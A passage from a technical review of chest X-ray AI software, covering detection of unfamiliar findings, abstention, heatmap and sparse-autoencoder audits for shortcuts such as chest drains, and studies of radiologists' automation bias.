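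Distance in feature space detected house numbers and X-rays of knees and hands almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on unfamiliar findings in chest films. When Berger and colleagues plotted the features, films with fractures overlapped heavily with the familiar ones. Two values in the last column are below 0.5, so the networks were slightly more confident on the unfamiliar films than on the familiar ones. Pneumonia usually appears as a lung opacity, so high confidence from a network trained on opacities may have been justified.

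ODIN is the exception, but its results come from two tests that used films from one hospital and classifiers trained on only two findings. Even with an AUROC of 0.841, the bell-curve assumption implies that a threshold that caught 95% of the films with an unfamiliar fracture would also reject about 59% of familiar films. ODIN's changes to the image also pushed nearly every output close to 100%, so the researchers had to rescale the outputs before anyone could sensibly choose a threshold.

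In-distribution voting reached 0.999 after training on only 3,088 foreign images, half of them X-rays of other body parts and half ordinary photographs. With photographs alone, the average was 0.913. Training on the 3,088 images didn't make the network worse at reading chest films, but adding more than 200,000 foreign images lowered its average AUROC by two to three points. The method nearly solves the problem of X-rays of other body parts, such as knees, being misfiled as chest films. But it would probably accept a chest film with pneumomediastinum, because such a film resembles those for which the network produces a high "no finding" output.

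### Films that change when rotated

A film can also be familiar and still be one on which the model is likely to fail. Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, looked for such films by rotating each one 15 and 30 degrees in both directions. They measured how far the rotation moved the film's features, as calculated by a separate network called RAD-DINO:

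$$s(x) = \sum_{t} \lVert z_t - z_0 \rVert_2$$

Here $z_0$ stands for the features of the original film and $z_t$ for those of a rotated copy. The calculation needs no labels, so a hospital could run it on every new film.

The team divided 42,918 MIMIC-CXR test films into four groups by this score and checked how well three models found four common conditions. The models generally missed more disease in the most sensitive group. For example, the model built on RAD-DINO detected 61% of cases of fluid around the lung in that group and 79% in the next most sensitive one. Yet its average confidence was highest in the most sensitive group, so anyone relying on confidence alone would have trusted its results on these films most.

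This is partly because patients in this group were younger (54 on average, compared with 65 in the most stable group) and fewer of them were ill. The models gave most of them confident, correct negative answers, which raised the average confidence. The gap in sensitivity remained after the researchers evened out how common each disease was. The AUROC for fluid was 0.925 in this group, so the model still ranked these films well, and a lower threshold for them might recover many of the missed cases. Shu and colleagues tested only conditions for which the models had labels, so nobody knows whether the score would also pick out a disease the models were not trained on.

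Small changes to the images can also reduce performance across a whole test set. In the CXR-LT competition, the organisers resized and shifted the test films by 10% and added noise to some of them. The winning model's main score on the 30 listed categories fell from 0.585 to 0.529.

### When the software declines to answer

If a model abstains on doubtful films, so that it answers $n$ of $N$ films and gets $e$ of those answers wrong, its coverage $c$ and its error rate $R$ are

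$$c = \frac{n}{N}, \qquad R = \frac{e}{n}$$

Abstaining more often lowers coverage, and it lowers the error rate if the doubtful films really are the ones the model gets wrong. These invented figures show a model for which that works well:

| Films answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| 800 | 40 | 80% | 5% |
| 500 | 10 | 50% | 2% |

Suppose five of the original 100 errors were films with pneumomediastinum that the model classified as normal. If their outputs were as low as those of healthy films, all five could still be among the 500 films on which the model does not abstain, and they would make up half the remaining errors. Abstaining more often would remove errors with uncertain outputs, but not these five.

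*Knowing When Not to Decide* (2025) proposes abstention for models that look for several chest findings at once. One of its two methods rejects outputs with high entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy reaches its maximum of 1 when $p$ is 0.5. In the earlier example of pneumomediastinum, no output has an entropy above about 0.4, so a rule that rejected a film only when an output had $p$ near 0.5 would accept this one.

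In *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) describe the same problem by sorting answers by whether they are right and whether the model is certain. At 80% coverage, the model in the table gives 760 answers that are right and certain and 40 that are wrong and certain, which are the dangerous ones. It withholds 140 that would have been right and 60 that would have been wrong. The researchers train Bayesian networks, which represent each weight as a range of plausible values, to be less certain when they are wrong. They note that an existing training method often leaves such networks overconfident on unfamiliar images, even though their main purpose is to express uncertainty.

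*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical imaging datasets, and none of the advanced methods consistently beat the plain softmax output at identifying wrong answers. A method that is better calibrated, or better at detecting images unlike the training data, may still be no better at identifying wrong answers on ordinary images.

*Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) describes a reliable confidence score as the only protection against vision-language models that barely use the image. That seems too strong, since developers can also test a model before release by withholding or swapping the image. But those tests measure a model's average behaviour, and a hospital also needs to know whether to trust the answer about a particular patient.

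### Diseases known only by name

The second task in CXR-LT 2026 tested whether models can find a disease from its name alone. It used six conditions: enlarged lymph nodes, large air pockets in the lung, goitre, infarction (tissue death from a blocked blood supply), low bone density and a curved spine. Teams could describe these in words but could not train on labelled images of them. The test used 305 X-rays from PadChest and 79 from the NIH, all labelled by radiologists.

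*Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team had an average AUROC of 0.807 on the unseen conditions, compared with 0.926 for its model on the 30 listed categories. The next two teams scored 0.671 and 0.590, and the other four were close to chance. The winner's vision-language model compared each film with written descriptions of the diseases. The reports it was trained on may well mention goitres and curved spines, so the conditions were probably less new to it than "unseen" suggests.

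Ranking films by how likely they were to show a disease was easier than deciding whether each film showed it. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the winning team's F1 score was 0.118, while three teams whose rankings were no better than chance scored 0.230. A model can score about 0.230 by flagging nearly every film for every disease. Without labelled cases of a disease, developers have little basis for choosing a better threshold.

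The task also differs from hospital use in two ways. First, every film in the PadChest and NIH test sets showed at least one of the six conditions, so the models had to tell the conditions apart but never had to distinguish them from healthy chests. Second, the organisers supplied the names of the conditions. A hospital can use such a model to look for goitre if it knows to ask about it, but can't use it this way to look for a disease nobody there has thought of.

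### What still gets through

The hardest case is a chest film whose only abnormality is subtle and looks unlike any the model was trained on. Suppose one film in 1,000 is like this, and a hospital adds a familiarity check that does as well as ODIN did on fractures. To have a 95% chance of catching that film, the check would have to send about 590 of the other 999 to a radiologist. If it could send only 5% of the others, it would have about a 41% chance of catching that film. A miss matters most where the software reports normal films by itself.

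Slight changes in how a hospital takes or processes its films can also go undetected. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* found that models' failures clustered in films with particular patterns of coarse and fine detail. Checks that use a network's features can miss such differences, so a film may seem familiar even though its fine texture has changed in a way that affects the model's answer.

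Developers can't test a model on every disease it lacks a label for, but they can hide known ones, as Shi and colleagues did. A developer with 30 labelled findings could hide one at a time, retrain the model, and report how many films showing only the hidden finding the model classifies as normal at the threshold hospitals will use. This would give buyers the miss rate that *CheXseen* doesn't report. That rate would still be a guess for other diseases, and a poor one for a disease that looks like none of the 30.

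## Whether inspection methods find a model's faults

Inspection methods can find some faults that affect a model as a whole, most reliably when the inspector already suspects a particular cue. They are much worse at showing which individual outputs are wrong. In a large test on chest X-rays, adding heatmaps to the model's own confidence barely improved the detection of errors, and at one site it made detection worse. A newer method that looks inside the network found that a model was using chest drains as a shortcut, without needing drain labels, but the researchers had built that shortcut into the training data themselves.

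### Faults in the model and errors on a film

A tool can be good enough for an auditor but useless to a radiologist, because an auditor looking for a general fault can combine evidence from hundreds of films, while a radiologist has to judge one flag from one film.

Suppose heatmaps highlight the chest drain in 70% of the films flagged by a pneumothorax detector that relies on drains, and in 30% of those flagged by a detector that ignores them. One heatmap that highlights the drain multiplies the odds that the detector relies on drains by only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If 14 of 20 heatmaps highlight the drain and the films are independent, the odds rise by a factor of $(7/3)^{8}$, or about 880.

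To do this calculation, the auditor needs to know how often heatmaps highlight the drain when a detector doesn't rely on it. Even knowing for certain whether a detector relies on drains wouldn't help the radiologist much, because one that does is still right about most patients who have a drain.

### How Grad-CAM draws a heatmap

Grad-CAM is a widely used way of making heatmaps for medical images. For one film and one finding $c$, it works as follows:

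1. Run the film through the network and keep the grids $f_k$ from the last filtering layer. Chapagai and colleagues used a DenseNet with 1,024 such grids, each of 10 by 10 cells.
2. For every cell, calculate the gradient of the raw score $s_c$, meaning how fast the score would rise if the value in that cell rose.
3. Average the gradients over the $n$ cells of each grid to get one weight per grid.
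4. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the grids together.
5. Set negative values to zero and enlarge the result to the size of the film.

In symbols, where $(u,v)$ is the position of a cell,

$$\alpha_{c,k} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial f_k(u,v)}, \qquad G_c(u,v) = \max\!\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\, f_k(u,v)\right)$$

Each cell of a 10 by 10 grid covers a hundredth of the film, so the heatmap is too coarse to show the outline of a small nodule or a thin rim of air.

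Many chest X-ray networks, including this DenseNet, average each grid before the final layer. Their raw score is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u,v} f_k(u,v)$$

where $b_c$ is a constant. Raising any cell of grid $k$ by a small amount raises the score by $w_{c,k}/n$ times that amount, so the gradient is the same everywhere and $\alpha_{c,k} = w_{c,k}/n$. Apart from the factor $1/n$, Grad-CAM therefore gives the positive part of the class activation map $M_c = \sum_k w_{c,k} f_k$ that came with CheXNet. The average of that map over all its cells is

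$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u,v} f_k(u,v) = s_c - b_c$$

The full map averages to the raw score, less a constant. Here is an invented example with four cells and two patterns, whose weights are 2 and −1:

| | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Pattern 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
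| Class activation map | 6 | 4 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Heatmap shown to the reader (before rescaling) | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | |

If the constant is −1, the raw score is 2 − 1 = 1 and the output is 0.73. The reader sees the evidence for the finding in the upper half of the film, but not the evidence against it in the lower half.

A heatmap shows how the evidence behind a flag is spread over the film, and the model's confidence reflects the total of that same evidence. A radiologist who sees a strong heatmap beside a confident flag may therefore count the same evidence twice. A confident false alarm also has a heatmap with a high average. The heatmap adds only the location of the evidence, which may be the same for wrong flags as for correct ones.

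### Early tests of heatmaps

The simplest test is whether heatmaps point to the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), by Saporta and colleagues, compared heatmaps with radiologists' marks on the same X-rays. The study covered seven methods and 10 conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. The heatmaps were less accurate than the radiologists. For Grad-CAM, one of the methods, the gap was largest when findings were small or had complex shapes. Grad-CAM located findings better when the model was more confident.

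If a heatmap's brightest point lies outside the collapsed part of a lung, the model may have used a shortcut, or the heatmap may be too coarse. Good localisation doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because a chest drain often lies right beside the collapsed lung and the model may be relying on the drain.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a heatmap depends on what the model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once, progressively through the layers or in one layer at a time, and compared the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that hardly changes can't help anyone find a fault in the trained weights. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which have no real connection to the images. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. For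 a handwritten zero, most methods produced similar heatmaps whether the network had learned from correct or shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, a variant of the method above, among those that failed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) points out that the results of these checks depend on the task, including the choice of images. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then passed, because its heatmaps highlighted the object that determined the label. When an image contains a single object, almost any heatmap will highlight it. Chest films pose a similar problem. The chest fills most of the image, so a heatmap that falls on it by chance still looks sensible.

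A heatmap that depends on a model's weights may still not be enough for an auditor. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artificial cues in sets of images and trained models that were shown to rely on them. They then tested whether explanations would reveal the cue to someone who didn't know what it was, using heatmaps, methods that measure a model's response to a named concept, and methods that list the training images with the most influence on an output. None was effective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps could also suggest that a sound model used a shortcut.

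That last result is a problem for the calculation with 20 heatmaps. If a sound detector's heatmaps highlighted the drain in 60% of films rather than 30%, the same 14 out of 20 would multiply the odds by only about 1.5. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes to measure this by comparing the explanations of models that use a shortcut with those of models that don't, and argues that some methods may reveal unknown cues after all. The comparison requires both kinds of model, which a developer can train but a hospital that has bought one finished product doesn't have.

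### Heatmaps at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues, whose study found that NIH thresholds missed nearly all the oedema at Stanford, also tested whether heatmaps can identify individual errors at a new hospital. They ran a DenseNet and a vision transformer on 25,554 films from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. Each pairing of a film and a finding counted as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were false alarms, depending on the model and the site, so a warning of individual errors would have been very useful.

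On 520 findings that radiologists had also located, the brightest point of the DenseNet's heatmap fell inside the diseased area 57.5% of the time, compared with 38.1% for the transformer and 88.8% for the radiologists. Results varied widely by finding. The DenseNet's brightest point fell inside an enlarged heart 96% of the time on X-rays from the NIH, but inside a thickened lung lining only 5% of the time on X-rays from Hanoi.

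To test for errors, the researchers needed to turn each heatmap into a number. They measured how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heatmap's total that falls on the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heatmap's total, $E$ is 1.5. A heatmap spread evenly over the image has an $E$ of 1. The idea is that a model that relies on the shoulder or the edge of the film is probably wrong.

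They compared $E$ with the model's confidence, measured by how far the score lay above the threshold. The AUROC here is the probability that a correct flag gets a higher value than a wrong one. The last column gives the change from adding $E$ to an error detector based on confidence and on whether a mirror image of the film gave a similar output. The researchers fitted this detector on NIH films, as a maker would before release. These are the DenseNet's results:

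| Site | AUROC, confidence alone | AUROC, heatmap alone | Change from adding the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

For the transformer, adding the heatmap changed the AUROC by less than 0.005 at every site. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site. Two other heatmap methods, LIME and SHAP, gave similar results. LIME hides patches of the film and measures how the output changes, while SHAP estimates each pixel's contribution to the output by comparison with other films.

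In Hanoi, the heatmap made the detector worse because the link between heatmaps and errors had reversed. In the NIH data, after accounting for confidence, flags with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector learned to rate them as likelier errors. In Hanoi, such flags were more likely to be right. This is probably partly because the DenseNet flagged a different mix of findings there. The NIH labels are also less reliable, so some of the "false alarms" in that data may have been real disease.

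Refitting the detector on local films helped it find missed findings, raising the AUROC by up to 0.052, but did not help it find false alarms. The researchers added the missed-findings analysis afterwards and consider it exploratory. They think a hospital with labelled local films would do better to use them to reset thresholds and confidence scores.

Both models passed the 2018 randomisation test, because replacing the final layer with random weights produced heatmaps almost unrelated to the originals. Passing that test is therefore weak evidence that a heatmap can reveal an error.

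The study's main weakness is that $E$ is a crude summary. A heatmap centred on a chest drain scores as well as one centred on the collapsed lung. A radiologist might tell them apart, but the study did not include a test with human readers. Still, heatmaps that lay mostly off the chest, the obvious warning sign, were rare with the DenseNet. Fewer than 3% of its flags had an $E$ below 1, and wrong flags looked about as plausible as correct ones.

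For warnings about individual films, confidence is more useful than heatmap concentration, though it helps only modestly. In Hanoi, 57% of the DenseNet's flags were false alarms. The share was 42% among the more confident half of flags and 50% among the half with the most concentrated heatmaps.

### Editing the film

An auditor who suspects a cue can test it by editing films, as in the audit described earlier. Researchers call an edited copy $x'$ of a film $x$ a counterfactual image if only the cue differs. The effect of the edit is the change in the raw score:

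$$\Delta = s(x') - s(x)$$

The left-right markers that DeGrave and colleagues swapped are one example, and RoentMod's edited findings are another.

Even a realistic edit may change more than the auditor intended. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) compared real films with images from RoentGen, a program that generates chest X-rays from text. The generated images looked convincing, but a network that responded only to contrast separated them from real films almost perfectly. If an edit to a chest drain also changes the contrast, the auditor can't tell which change the model responded to.

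One remedy is to run films through the editing software without asking for a change and measure $\Delta$ for those too. Suppose adding a drain raises the score by 1.8 on average and an empty edit raises it by 0.2. The drain then accounts for about 1.6, which multiplies the odds of a reported pneumothorax by about five. This is stronger evidence than any heatmap and requires only the model's scores, but it can test only features that somebody has already thought of, such as drains.

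### Shortcut detectives

Zhang and colleagues designed their contrast network to check a training set before anyone builds a model from it. They call such networks shortcut detectives. They took 46,894 films labelled "no finding" from MIMIC-CXR, split them at random into two halves, and altered the contrast of one half. Since neither half should have contained disease, a network could learn to separate them only by contrast. They trained other networks on sharpness in the same way.

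The researchers then tested each detection model twice on films from COVID-19-positive and COVID-19-negative patients at Henry Ford Health in Michigan. The original films came from the same hospitals over the same months, so a model should not be able to separate the two groups, and the AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. After the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one group's films, a model should separate them easily, and the AUROCs were 1.00.

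The team then ran the detectives on other collections. An AUROC far from 0.5 in either direction means that the two groups differ in contrast or sharpness:

| Films compared | Sharpness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx, an open collection: positive and negative | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin: positive and negative | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Valencia region, Spain: positive and negative | 0.47 | 0.56 |
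| MIDRC, from many institutions: positive and negative | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Real films and RoentGen images | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The warning about COVIDx was justified. A model trained on it had an AUROC of 1.00 on COVIDx test films but only 0.57 to 0.61 on films from the Wisconsin, Valencia and MIDRC collections. A model trained on the Henry Ford films had 0.78 on Henry Ford test films and 0.75 to 0.79 on the other collections. A buyer who compared only the makers' internal results would have chosen the model that did worse on outside films. The two training sets may have differed in other ways, so contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole gap.

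A clean result applies only to the cues tested, because each detective tests for one cue that somebody has to name in advance. The Valencia films passed both checks, yet DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on films from that region did badly elsewhere. The method also inspects the data rather than the finished model, so it is mostly a tool for developers.

### Grouping films by fine detail

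Auditors can search for groups of films on which a model does badly without naming a cue at all. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* comes from researchers at AZmed, a company that makes X-ray software. They used a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves from coarse to fine. If $S(u,v)$ is the strength of one wave and $\Omega(r)$ the set of all waves of fineness $r$, the film's profile is

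$$P(r) = \frac{1}{|\Omega(r)|}\sum_{(u,v)\in\Omega(r)} S(u,v)$$

Researchers trained networks on CheXpert to find atelectasis, consolidation or fluid around the lung, and tested them on films from MIMIC-CXR, PadChest and the NIH. They grouped films whose profiles had similar shapes, put those that fitted no group into one outlier set, and calculated the AUROC for each group and the outlier set.

Performance was worse on the outliers than on average in seven of the nine combinations of finding and dataset. The clearest case was fluid around the lung in the NIH films, where the AUROC was 0.835 overall and 0.645 among the outliers. Sorting the same films by age, sex or direction of the rays produced no group with an AUROC below 0.82, so an ordinary subgroup analysis would have missed the problem. The average drop across the nine combinations was 0.086, compared with 0.025 and 0.032 for two established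 methods of finding unfamiliar images.

In the other two combinations, both from PadChest, the network did better on the outliers than on the rest. A hospital that distrusted every film with an unusual profile would be wrong in those cases, so it would need labelled local films to learn whether the network does better or worse on such films. The method also doesn't explain the films it identifies. The researchers looked for visible or demographic differences that would account for the results but found none.

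### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to read the network's internal values directly. Inside a network, each value usually responds to several things at once, so a list of raw values means little to a person. The autoencoder rewrites the list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero, in the hope that each remaining entry stands for one recognisable thing. If $x$ is the list of internal values,

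$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to make the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$, by reducing

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction for one entry, or feature. Suppose a network has two internal values, the direction for a collapsed lung is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for a drain is (1, 0). A film with internal values of (5, 4) is then five units of collapsed lung plus two of drain. An inspector could not have learned that from either raw value alone. To name a feature, researchers usually give a language model examples that strongly activate the feature and ask what the examples have in common.

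Most features may have no clear meaning. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, a vision-language model that drafts chest X-ray reports. They extracted 16,384 features, had a language model describe nearly all of them, and tested whether each description predicted when the feature would be active on new examples. Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, the level of guessing. The language model saw only text, so it may have missed the visual meaning of some features.

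One of the clearest features responded to the placement or removal of chest tubes. This shows that MAIRA-2 represents chest tubes, but it may not use them to diagnose a pneumothorax. To test what a feature does, the researchers added its direction to the model's internal values and compared the new report with the old one. Side effects were more common than the intended changes. Even for the best feature, only 11% of reports changed in the intended way and no other. When the researchers strengthened a feature for notifying a doctor by telephone, MAIRA-2 added a pneumothorax to one report. Because these edits change so much else, an inspector can't learn much from them about a model's reliance on one cue.

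Sceptics also ask whether these features reflect what a model has learned, or whether an autoencoder would find similar ones in an untrained network. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, using CT and MRI images rather than chest X-rays. They trained autoencoders on two trained networks and on a copy of one of them, BiomedParse, with random weights.

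The autoencoders reproduced up to 92% of the variation in the untrained copy's values and up to 94% in the trained BiomedParse's, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the features mean anything. In tests of identifying anatomy, however, the best features from the trained model reached an AUROC of about 0.82, roughly 90% of the model's own 0.907, while those from the untrained copy reached at most 0.65. Scores for whether each feature stood for one thing overlapped, ranging from 0.04 to 0.20 for the untrained copy and from 0.04 to 0.39 for the trained model, depending on the settings.

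This check randomised the network, so it shows that training the network matters. It doesn't show whether the autoencoder's directions are better than random directions in the same trained network. That comparison is more relevant to an inspector because it would show what the autoencoder itself contributes. The images also showed normal anatomy, so the study can't show whether the features capture disease.

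### An audit for the drain shortcut

Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for looking inside AI models, tried to find a shortcut this way in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). They took 576 CheXpert films with both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. They trained a simple classifier on the image features of RAD-DINO, a network for chest X-rays.

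They then trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's values and kept the 120 that best separated the two groups of films. Without drain labels, a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored each feature from 0 to 10 for how likely it was to be a cue that isn't itself evidence of pneumothorax. It gave 38 features a score of 8 or more. These included one for a tube crossing the chest, which had one of the highest scores, and others for heart monitor wires, text printed on the film, and the image border.

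To test whether these cues mattered, the researchers retrained the classifier with a penalty for using them. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and an unwanted direction $v$, the simplest version of the new loss is

$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(w \cdot v)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They measured accuracy separately for the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain, and reported the lowest. It was 33% for the original classifier and 56% for one trained on films with equal numbers of all four combinations. Several versions of the penalty matched or beat 56%, although the language model had chosen the cues. The repair is good evidence that the classifier had relied on at least some of them.

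The demonstration is promising but easier than a real audit. Real shortcuts are rarely perfect, and the researchers knew this one was there. To work out the unwanted directions, they used 600 further films balanced for drains, which a developer who had never thought of drains couldn't have assembled. Each of the four test groups had only 25 patients, so the improvement from 33% to 56% amounts to about six patients. An auditor would also have a long list to check, with 38 of 120 features flagged, and some of the cues on it may have had no effect on the classifier.

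### Classifiers built from named patterns

Rudin would prefer developers to build models that people can follow from the start. Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) attempt this for chest X-rays in *CXR-LanIC*, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder. They reduced about 1.5 million candidate features to 5,000 patterns, including 400 for medical devices and 500 for image artefacts. For each finding, a final layer adds up 20 to 50 of these patterns using visible weights. An inspector could check, for instance, whether a device pattern has a large weight for fluid around the lung, and delete the pattern if it does.

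Nobody can do that yet, because the patterns have no names. The researchers plan to have a language model name them and radiologists check the results. The design is also a problem, because the patterns come from the film and the radiologist's report, and the labels come from that same report. If the final classifier needs the report too, as the description suggests, it could find the answer in the text, but a hospital wants the software's answer before the report exists. *CXR-LanIC* therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a chest X-ray model would lose by being interpretable.

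### What a clean inspection is worth

Which of these methods an auditor can use depends on what the maker will share.

| Method | What the inspector needs | Can it reveal a cue nobody suspected? |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps from many films | The network itself, for Grad-CAM | Not reliably |
| Edited films | The software's scores | No |
| Shortcut detectives | The labelled training films | No |
| Grouping by fine detail | The software's scores and labelled local films | It finds the films, but not the cue |
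| Sparse autoencoder | The network's internal values | It did for a planted shortcut |

Makers rarely share a network or its training films, so most hospitals could only inspect a model by editing films and grouping them. Outsiders can't use the method most likely to find an unsuspected cue. A rule requiring inspection would have to make makers do it themselves or give an independent auditor access to the network.

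How much an inspection should reassure a buyer depends on how many faults it misses. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a serious shortcut, and inspection finds 60% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the sound models. It then flags 20 models, 12 of them correctly, and passes 80, eight of which have a shortcut. A model that passes therefore has a 10% chance of having a shortcut, compared with 20% before inspection. If inspection finds only 30% of the shortcuts, that chance is still about 16%.

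These rates are invented, and none of the studies above measured them across a range of real chest X-ray models. Researchers could measure them by planting faults in some models and giving these, along with unaltered models, to inspectors who don't know which are which. Adebayo and colleagues came closest to such a trial, and the methods they tested did badly.

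## Whether radiologists catch the model's errors

Radiologists catch some of the software's errors, but not reliably enough to make a poor model safe. In experiments, doctors are less accurate with a wrong output than with none, and a heatmap that shows the fault hardly helps. Recent studies of chest X-ray software have mostly measured how much time it saves. In the largest randomised trial, radiologists reported films sooner when software moved suspicious ones up the worklist, but patients did not get a lung cancer diagnosis sooner. The trial could not show whether the software prevented or caused missed cancers, because radiologists had it in both groups.

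### What the reader has to do

Makers sell most chest X-ray software on the premise that a radiologist makes the final decision, though the FDA doubts that users can reliably see errors. This protects patients only if the radiologist reads the film independently, notices where her reading differs from the software's output, and knows when to overrule it. If she always overruled the software, or never did, one of the two readings would be useless.

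Let $Se$ be the software's sensitivity, $a$ the share of its correct flags that radiologists accept, and $r$ the share of the cases it misses that they find anyway. Together they find

$$Se_{\text{both}} = a\,Se + r\,(1-Se)$$

Suppose the software finds 90 of 100 pneumothoraces and radiologists accept every correct flag. If they also find seven of the ten it misses, the total is 97. If the absence of a flag makes them look less carefully and they find only four, the total is 94. That may still be better than radiologists working alone, but three patients are worse off because radiologists missed pneumothoraces they would have found if they had looked as carefully as usual.

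### Automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?* defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation. A radiologist with this bias may accept a false alarm, or miss a finding because the software didn't mark it.

The clearest estimates come from mammography. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% and 20% correctly. These gaps overstate the harm of a wrong suggestion compared with no suggestion, because correct suggestions also helped readers.

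A study published in July 2026 compared readers' performance on mammograms with and without AI software. The software missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 test cases and raised false alarms in another 14 (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these cancers less often and for less time.

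If those two percentages also applied to chest films, radiologists would find 85% of cases alone and 39% of the cases the software misses. If they accepted every correct flag, using the software would increase the number of cases they find only if its own sensitivity were above 75%. If they rejected one correct flag in ten, its sensitivity would have to be above 90%. In the Ankara test described earlier, one product found 61% of cases of fluid around the lung. Radiologists using it would find about 76% of cases if they accepted every correct flag, compared with 85% alone.

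The mammography figures may not apply to chest X-rays, because *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) suggests that readers respond differently with different kinds of image. In this pilot study on chest X-rays, the software's marks changed how long radiologists looked at a lesion and how much of the lungs they covered. Wrong advice from people can cause errors too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI, and wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label.

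### When the output appears

A hospital can show the radiologist the model's output from the start, after she has formed an opinion, or after she has signed the report. Showing it from the start probably saves the most time, but she may never form an opinion of her own.

Readers can still be misled by a model's errors even if they interpret the X-ray before seeing its output. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images, then saw a heatmap and the software's yes-or-no decision, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the software was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). These figures don't show how much worse participants would have done if they had seen the output first.

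Software that runs only after the radiologist has finished the report can't influence the first reading. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* tested this approach on 25,104 films at two hospitals. The software disagreed with the report on 5,289 of them, and an outside radiologist who reviewed these found 47 with a clinically relevant finding that the report had left out. The review took less than five hours, or about six minutes for each film with a missed finding. The reviewer spent an average of three seconds on each film, so may have wrongly dismissed some of the disagreements, and the method can't find anything that both the software and the first radiologist missed.

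### A biased model with a heatmap

In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known test of whether explanations help doctors notice a faulty model. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took an online survey. Each saw nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI, six with a model's predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

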